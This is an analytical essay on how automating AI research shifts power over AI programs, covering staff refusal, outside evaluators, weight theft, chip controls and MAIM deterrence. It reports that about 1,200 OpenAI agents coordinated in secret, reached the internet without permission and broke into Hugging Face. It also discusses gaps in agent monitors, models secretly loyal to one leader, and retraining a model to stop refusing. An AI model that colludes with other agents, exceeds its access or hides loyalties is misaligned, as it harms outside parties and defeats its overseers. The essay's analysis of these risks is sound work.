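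People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and enough refusals could stop them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that automation could remove this check, because AI systems that did this work would make human cooperation unnecessary. The argument also applies inside an AI company. A chief executive who wanted a model secretly loyal to one person would today need engineers to build that loyalty into it, and some of them might refuse or tell others. With automated researchers, a very small group could do it alone.

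Davidson and his co-authors focus on extreme cases, but their argument also covers ordinary disputes, such as whether to release a model that some of the staff consider unsafe. In either case, employees can stop working or tell someone outside the company. Automation affects these two forms of refusal differently.

A work stoppage pressures a leader only as much as the program depends on the people who stop. If AI has taken over execution, a strike by 90 engineers may have little effect, while a refusal by ten research leads could do more damage than before. Partial automation therefore shifts leverage from the engineers to the few people who direct the research. They keep that leverage only as long as AI can't replace them. If AI could take over their work within a few months, a leader determined to go ahead might accept the delay.

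Even someone the program could easily replace can tell outsiders about an abuse, so the chance of exposure depends on how many people know. Suppose each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, the chance that everyone stays silent is about 1 in 38,000. If ten know, it is 35 per cent, and if three know, it is 73 per cent. For a small group, the real chance of silence could be higher than these figures, because a leader can choose its members for loyalty.

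Automation may also make it harder for the remaining staff to act together. An Anthropic employee said colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run. Claude now handles these requests faster, but the employee called each one "a lost bid for human collaboration". People who rarely need each other's help may be slower to trust each other in a dispute with management.

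### What else could restrain an automated program

Davidson and his co-authors don't think the loss of this check is inevitable. Other institutions can also act without depending on a program's employees. A government can prosecute executives, cut the power to a data centre, or order a company to stop using a model, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June 2026. But it first has to learn that something is wrong. When a company uses its best models internally for months before release, regulators who follow only public releases will be looking at the previous generation.

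A board of directors could gain power from automation. In 2023, OpenAI's board had to fear that the staff would leave with Altman. If AI systems had done most of the work, the board could have replaced the chief executive and kept the company running. But this holds only if the AI systems obey the board. A chief executive who controls the passwords and the training process could ignore the directors with less risk than before automation.

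Outside evaluators have already shown they can correct a company's account. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated from its figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

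METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and decline requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show competitors how to go faster.

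Anthropic now plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Hosting several organisations would make it harder for the company to punish any one of them for criticising it. But if the company can still withdraw access at any time, the evaluators have less security than an employee whose skills it needs.

Evaluators also need employees to explain what the evidence means. In interviews, employees told METR what internal figures meant, and fewer people will be able to do that if agents do most of the work. Logs can replace some of these explanations, but nobody can read them all. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions. According to IT之家, the company's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and pass only the 50 or so most urgent to a person. AI systems therefore already do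 most of the monitoring as well as much of the work. Their monitoring can have gaps. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents, Bot Mutiny reports.

The AI systems might refuse too. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight research tasks in TasteVal, though nobody was trying to abuse it. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. If this works, every copy would refuse, which no human workforce has ever done. But whoever controls the training can train a model to stop refusing, and a leader planning an abuse would have good reason to do so first. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want independent experts to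 check models for hidden loyalties, but the company could refuse to give those experts the access they need.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how staff and outside evaluators can depend on each other. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

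The three researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may break a real confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and an AI company has good reasons to protect its training methods. Outsiders would have to see the messages and the rules to judge whether OpenAI's response was fair.

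OpenAI was willing to do without the three researchers, but this is weak evidence that it didn't depend on them, since a company may dismiss even a valuable employee it believes leaked secrets. Safety researchers, who look for faults in a program's models, can also be essential even if the models would improve just as fast without them, or faster because fewer people would ask for delays. These researchers have little power over a program's leaders by stopping work, so their influence depends more on what they can tell a board, a regulator or an evaluator.

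Whichever account is right, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR may be more careful the next time an evaluator asks them a question.

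## What a rival gains by taking people, model weights or computing power

OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling information, and information is much of what a rival gains by hiring from a leading program. A program can also lose its advantage when a thief copies its model weights or a government cuts off its access to chips. Each of these losses may take away something the program was using, give a rival something it lacked, or both.

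| What happens | Does it deprive the program? | Does it equip the rival? | How long does recovery take? | What does automation change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival hires a key researcher | Yes, of the person's work and judgment | Yes, with the same judgment and whatever the person knows | Months or years with a human successor, days if an AI system can take over | The program loses more while AI handles only execution, and much less once AI can also set direction |
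| A rival copies the weights | No, the program still has them | Yes, if the rival has the chips to run them | The program can't take the copy back, but regains its lead with a better model | The copy becomes a research workforce |
| The program loses computing power | Yes | Usually not | Months or years, depending on the supply of chips | The program loses automated researchers as well as experiments |

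In a race, both effects count:

reduction in lead = months the program loses + months the rival gains

In an invented example, a program is eight months ahead of a rival. The rival hires one of its researchers, which delays the program by 1.2 months and saves the rival two, so the lead shrinks to 4.8 months. If the rival instead copies a model that moves it forward by four months, the lead falls to four months, although the program hasn't slowed at all. Losing enough chips to halve its speed for a year would set the program back six months and leave it two months ahead. A company that looked only at its own slowdown would miss the effect of the copied model entirely.

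Wallstreetcn reports that human resources staff at Chinese AI companies mind less when a researcher leaves to found a start-up than when a competitor hires the person. The employer loses the same work either way, but one investor points out that a founder at least isn't helping to build up a competitor.

### Copied weights as a research workforce

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND concentrates on weights because they result from all the difficult parts of building a model. A rival with a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure of the network before training) and enough chips to run the model, rather than the chips, data and training methods needed to reproduce the weights.

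Training a model costs far more than running a copy of it. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, while running a model at that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. If a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 tokens, as Chan and colleagues estimate, that much work from a copied model would have cost under $2.50.

Stealing GPT-4's weights wouldn't have given a rival a substitute for researchers, because GPT-4 couldn't do their job. The weights of an automated researcher would give a thief the equivalent of a trained employee, and the thief could run as many copies as its chips allowed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. A rival couldn't hire that many researchers away from a program in one day, but with enough chips it could get the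 same labour by stealing a single file.

A rival that steals model weights needs spare chips to run them, and the number of chips limits how many automated researchers it can run. On the central estimate by Chan and colleagues, a rival with a hundredth of the computing power that OpenAI has for running models could run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers. But today's agents cost more to run than the GPT-4 figures suggest. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day, and giving 1,000 researchers that much would cost a rival about $150 million a year.

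The thief would also lack much of what makes the model useful to its developer, such as experiment logs and the software through which agents work. The weights don't contain instructions for training the next model either. Copies of an automated researcher could try to work out how to train it, but they would need chips for the experiments too.

A copied model loses its advantage as other developers catch up. The gap between closed models, whose weights companies keep to themselves, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, is one guide to how quickly this happens. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. The gap is wider for some skills. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put it at six to seven months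 for hacking, in an October 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

On these figures, a thief who copied a model on the day of its release would have about four months before anyone could download an equally capable model for free. A thief who copied it three months before release would have about seven months.

However, the rival keeps any research that the copied model does before the model goes out of date. If the copy doubles the speed of the rival's research for four months, the rival gains four extra months of progress. Faster progress also makes a delay of the same length more serious. If frontier models improved twice as quickly while open-weight models stayed four months behind, the gap would grow from 8 points to 16.

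In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies expect to steal an American company's model only once, because the company will tighten its security afterwards. A model stolen early would soon be obsolete, but waiting risks losing access. They wait until February 2027 and take Agent-2, which has roughly tripled its developer's rate of algorithmic progress. China still can't catch up, because it has fewer chips, and by March the American company has a better model. This outcome depends on how many chips the forecasters gave each side, so the story illustrates how the value of stolen weights can be limited by a lack of computing power, but it is not evidence that a theft would fail.

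It is not publicly known whether a capable state could take the weights of a leading model today. Wildeford and Delaney judge in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China very likely could if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with them about much else, but they also call security at most AI companies remarkably lax in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Both assessments date from 2025, and neither rests on a test of any company's defences. In 2026 the American think tank IFP was still recommending that the United States write guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility, so there was probably no accepted standard yet.

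### Chip limits as evidence

Export controls offer some evidence of what a program loses when it loses its chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres outside China had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them.

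Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these chips entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). If half as many releases means half as much progress, Moonshot would lose six months of progress for every year without the chips. Losing a researcher whose absence slowed it by 10 per cent would set it back 1.2 months over the same year. Losing the chips would then set Moonshot back as much as losing five such researchers, if the effects of losing each researcher added up.

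This forecast concerns a loss that may never be total, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to stress the damage. The later releases might also be bigger improvements. But the forecast fits the interviews in which researchers at leading companies named experiments, not labour, as the main constraint.

Moonshot's own models, however, are evidence that skilled people matter. Its Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scores 147. Going by Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing power to train as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 took about 86 times as much. Epoch labels its figures for the two American models speculative, and Moonshot could learn from methods that others had already published. Even so, the estimates would have to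 be enormously wrong to explain a factor of 86. Companies clearly differ a great deal in what they get out of a chip, and some of that difference must come from what their people know. A recruiter quoted in the Wallstreetcn article says that computing power and data go to waste without the right people.

Automation makes losing chips more harmful. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally in a program, and the production formula has ρ = 0. If people do the research, losing half the chips reduces output by 29 per cent, because all the labour remains. If AI systems do the research on the same chips, the program also loses half its labour, and output falls by 50 per cent.

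A program's recovery from losing computing hardware depends on whether it can buy replacements. German universities recovered from the bombing of their buildings sooner than from the loss of scientists, but they were free to buy building materials. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. If manufacturers then sell those chips to another program, that program gains the computing power that the first one could not replace.

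### The proposal to deter rivals by threatening data centres

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (now Meta's AI chief) base a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability. They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage a project to build it than wait for the project to succeed. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

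MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, because a state would act before its rival's project succeeded rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. Its options would range from espionage to covert and open cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Under the proposal, data centres and their supporting infrastructure are the main targets, and they should be built in remote places so that an attack would be less likely to kill civilians.

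The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems carries out AI research with no human involvement. A program at that stage no longer depends on particular researchers, so hiring them away would hardly slow it. A state that wanted to stop it would have to interfere with the machines. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, writing as someone involved in the original paper, adds that stealing weights is arguably sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between states.

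Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat would work. AI improves gradually, so unlike with a nuclear launch, there is no clear moment when a rival must act. An attack might also achieve little, because the target can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. It could even start a war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese government might rather risk American dominance than attack.

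States may also misjudge how far a rival has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 although DeepSeek had used far less hardware than its American competitors. A state that counted only chips would have missed the improvements in DeepSeek's algorithms. If a rival stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, that state might also mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Arnold suggests tracking talent as well as chips, energy and new methods. But agents who spy on a project to measure its progress can also steal its secrets, so the monitoring that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires could help the monitoring state advance its own AI program.

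Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state which gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less for research, and might choose less alarming methods. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, arguing that sabotage can slow a project even if nobody knows who did it, and that deterrence can work without an exact red line.

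Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with another critic, David Abecassis, about how long a recursion would take. Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. On the longer timetable, a state could notice a recursion and react, but it would also have more time to make a mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* says an effective response depends on there being a level of progress that outsiders can detect and at which stopping a project is enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

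Even successful sabotage would probably only delay a project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that deterrence is more likely to slow AI progress than to halt it permanently. A project that loses its data centres still has its researchers, its training methods and probably a copy of its weights, so it can continue from where it stopped once it has chips again. The delay would last longest if the attacker or its allies also controlled the supply of new chips.

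### Whether rivals lose interest in people

Violence against researchers is wrong and generally unlawful, however much a program depends on them. Automation changes what a rival can gain by hiring researchers or learning what they know.

If copies of an AI system can do everyone's work, a rival gains nothing by hiring people merely to slow a program down. While people still choose the experiments, though, hiring one of the best of them may help the rival more than it harms the program. For example, a program might have enough chips for 100 trials a year and a research lead whose choices succeed 9 per cent of the time. If a rival hires the lead and the deputy who takes over makes choices that succeed 8 per cent of the time, the program loses one success a year. The rival gains three a year if it has the same number of chips and its previous lead's choices succeeded only 6 per cent of the time.

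The rival gets this benefit only if it lets the newcomer decide what to run. Chinese companies seem to understand this. According to Wallstreetcn, Tencent puts well-known researchers from American laboratories in charge of teams or its whole model effort. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, spent eight months recruiting Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of research at Google DeepMind, to run the Seed division. Wu's predecessor was an experienced engineer who had worked mainly on search, recommendation and advertising. ByteDance already had money and chips, so it apparently hired Wu for his experience directing the training of large models.

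A rival that is behind may also need people for longer than the leader does. If the leading program can replace its research director with AI in January and its rival is four months behind, the director's judgment is still useful to the rival until May. If the director joined the rival during those months, the leading program's work wouldn't slow down, but its lead could shrink.

Recruits bring knowledge of their former employer's methods as well as their own judgment. An insider at one large Chinese AI company, quoted in the Wallstreetcn article, says the company is modelling its data operation on ByteDance's and hiring for it position by position, doubling the pay of people who move. The company wants the system that ByteDance's staff operate, so it will pay even for people ByteDance could easily replace. Knowledge of a rival's methods is less valuable if AI systems can rediscover them,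 but the systems need chips to do that, so the company with the fewest chips gains most from hiring someone who remembers which experiments failed.

Access can make a person important regardless of talent. RAND notes that many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture, which is small enough for one of them to memorise and take out of the company. The weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, but some employees can reach the systems that store them. A systems administrator of average ability could therefore be more useful to a thief than the company's best scientist. Automation may reduce the number of people with this access, but a program still needs some of them to run and secure its data centres, and each may control more than before.

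AI agents can misuse access too. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete hacking tests separately. Instead they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. A program that replaces its staff with agents still has to watch for insider threats, and among a much larger number of insiders.

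### Protecting a program

A program that believes copies of a model can replace individual researchers should put most of its effort into securing its weights and keeping its data centres running. A program that believes judgment is becoming the scarce input should try harder to keep its senior people and prepare others to take over. Most programs have reason to do both, but the two efforts can interfere with each other.

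Paying people more to stay is the simplest response to recruiters. At the end of 2025 ByteDance raised its spending on bonuses by 35 per cent and introduced new job grades with higher pay limits. It also gives staff in its AI businesses special shares, named after its Doubao chatbot, which they can sell back to the company at a stated price. An investor quoted by Wallstreetcn says that share options keep people whom a competitor might hire, but not those who really want to start a company. Higher pay also doesn't protect a program if its research director falls ill, and managers who feel sure of keeping the director may neglect to train a successor.

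A deputy who may succeed the director needs to make real decisions about how to use the program's chips. At first, the deputy will run some wasteful experiments that the director would have avoided. Each large run also makes the deputy more attractive to competitors. Giving several people authority reduces both problems, because the program no longer relies on one successor. It also makes it harder for a single leader to misuse the program, but it requires more people to know the program's secrets.

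The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. If each person who knows the training recipe has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, a group of 20 has a 2 per cent chance of at least one leak, and a group of 200 has an 18 per cent chance. But the larger group can cope much better when five members leave. A program can share its recipe widely if the recipe goes out of date within months, because a leaked copy soon loses its value, but it has more reason for secrecy if it depends on a method it expects to use for years.

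Written records create a similar conflict. As long as a recipe exists mainly in people's heads, a rival has to hire those people or persuade them to talk. Once the program writes the recipe down for colleagues and agents to use, a thief can take all of it in a file far smaller than the weights. Logs from automated research make this worse because they also record failures, and knowing what failed saves a rival the most money. The program can divide the records so that each team sees only its part, but then nobody outside the top group learns how the parts fit together.

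Weights are easier to protect than architecture and recipes without restricting the work. RAND points out that most staff need to use a model but don't need to read its weights, so a company can give them an interface that answers requests but makes copying difficult. Thousands of people can then work with an automated researcher, while very few could take its weights. A company can't withhold architecture and recipes from its researchers in the same way, because they have to understand them to improve them.

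Stricter measures hinder a program's own researchers more. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some tests and uses of automated researchers to take place on isolated networks, which would make it harder to get weights out. People who work on such networks can't easily look things up or share results with colleagues elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a program with very tight security to lose some of its talent. When the United States barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's own foreign researchers lost access to their best tools. A program that still depends on a few people's judgment could lose more from rules that drive them away than from a theft.

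Unlike secrets, data centres make a program safer when it has more of them. If it splits its automated researchers evenly across five sites, losing one site removes a fifth of its capacity instead of all of it. But each site needs a copy of the weights and staff who can access it, so a thief has five places to try. A program could keep its most valuable model at one or two well-guarded sites and run older models elsewhere, but it would then lose its best automated researchers if it lost those sites.

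Strategists disagree about whether stronger defences make conflict between states less likely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which they think would help deter an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

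For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to work, a program's security would have to fall within a narrow range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this as security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for other states to follow a project's progress and sabotage it. Companies have little reason to aim for that range, since a state that can get in to damage a model can probably copy it too.
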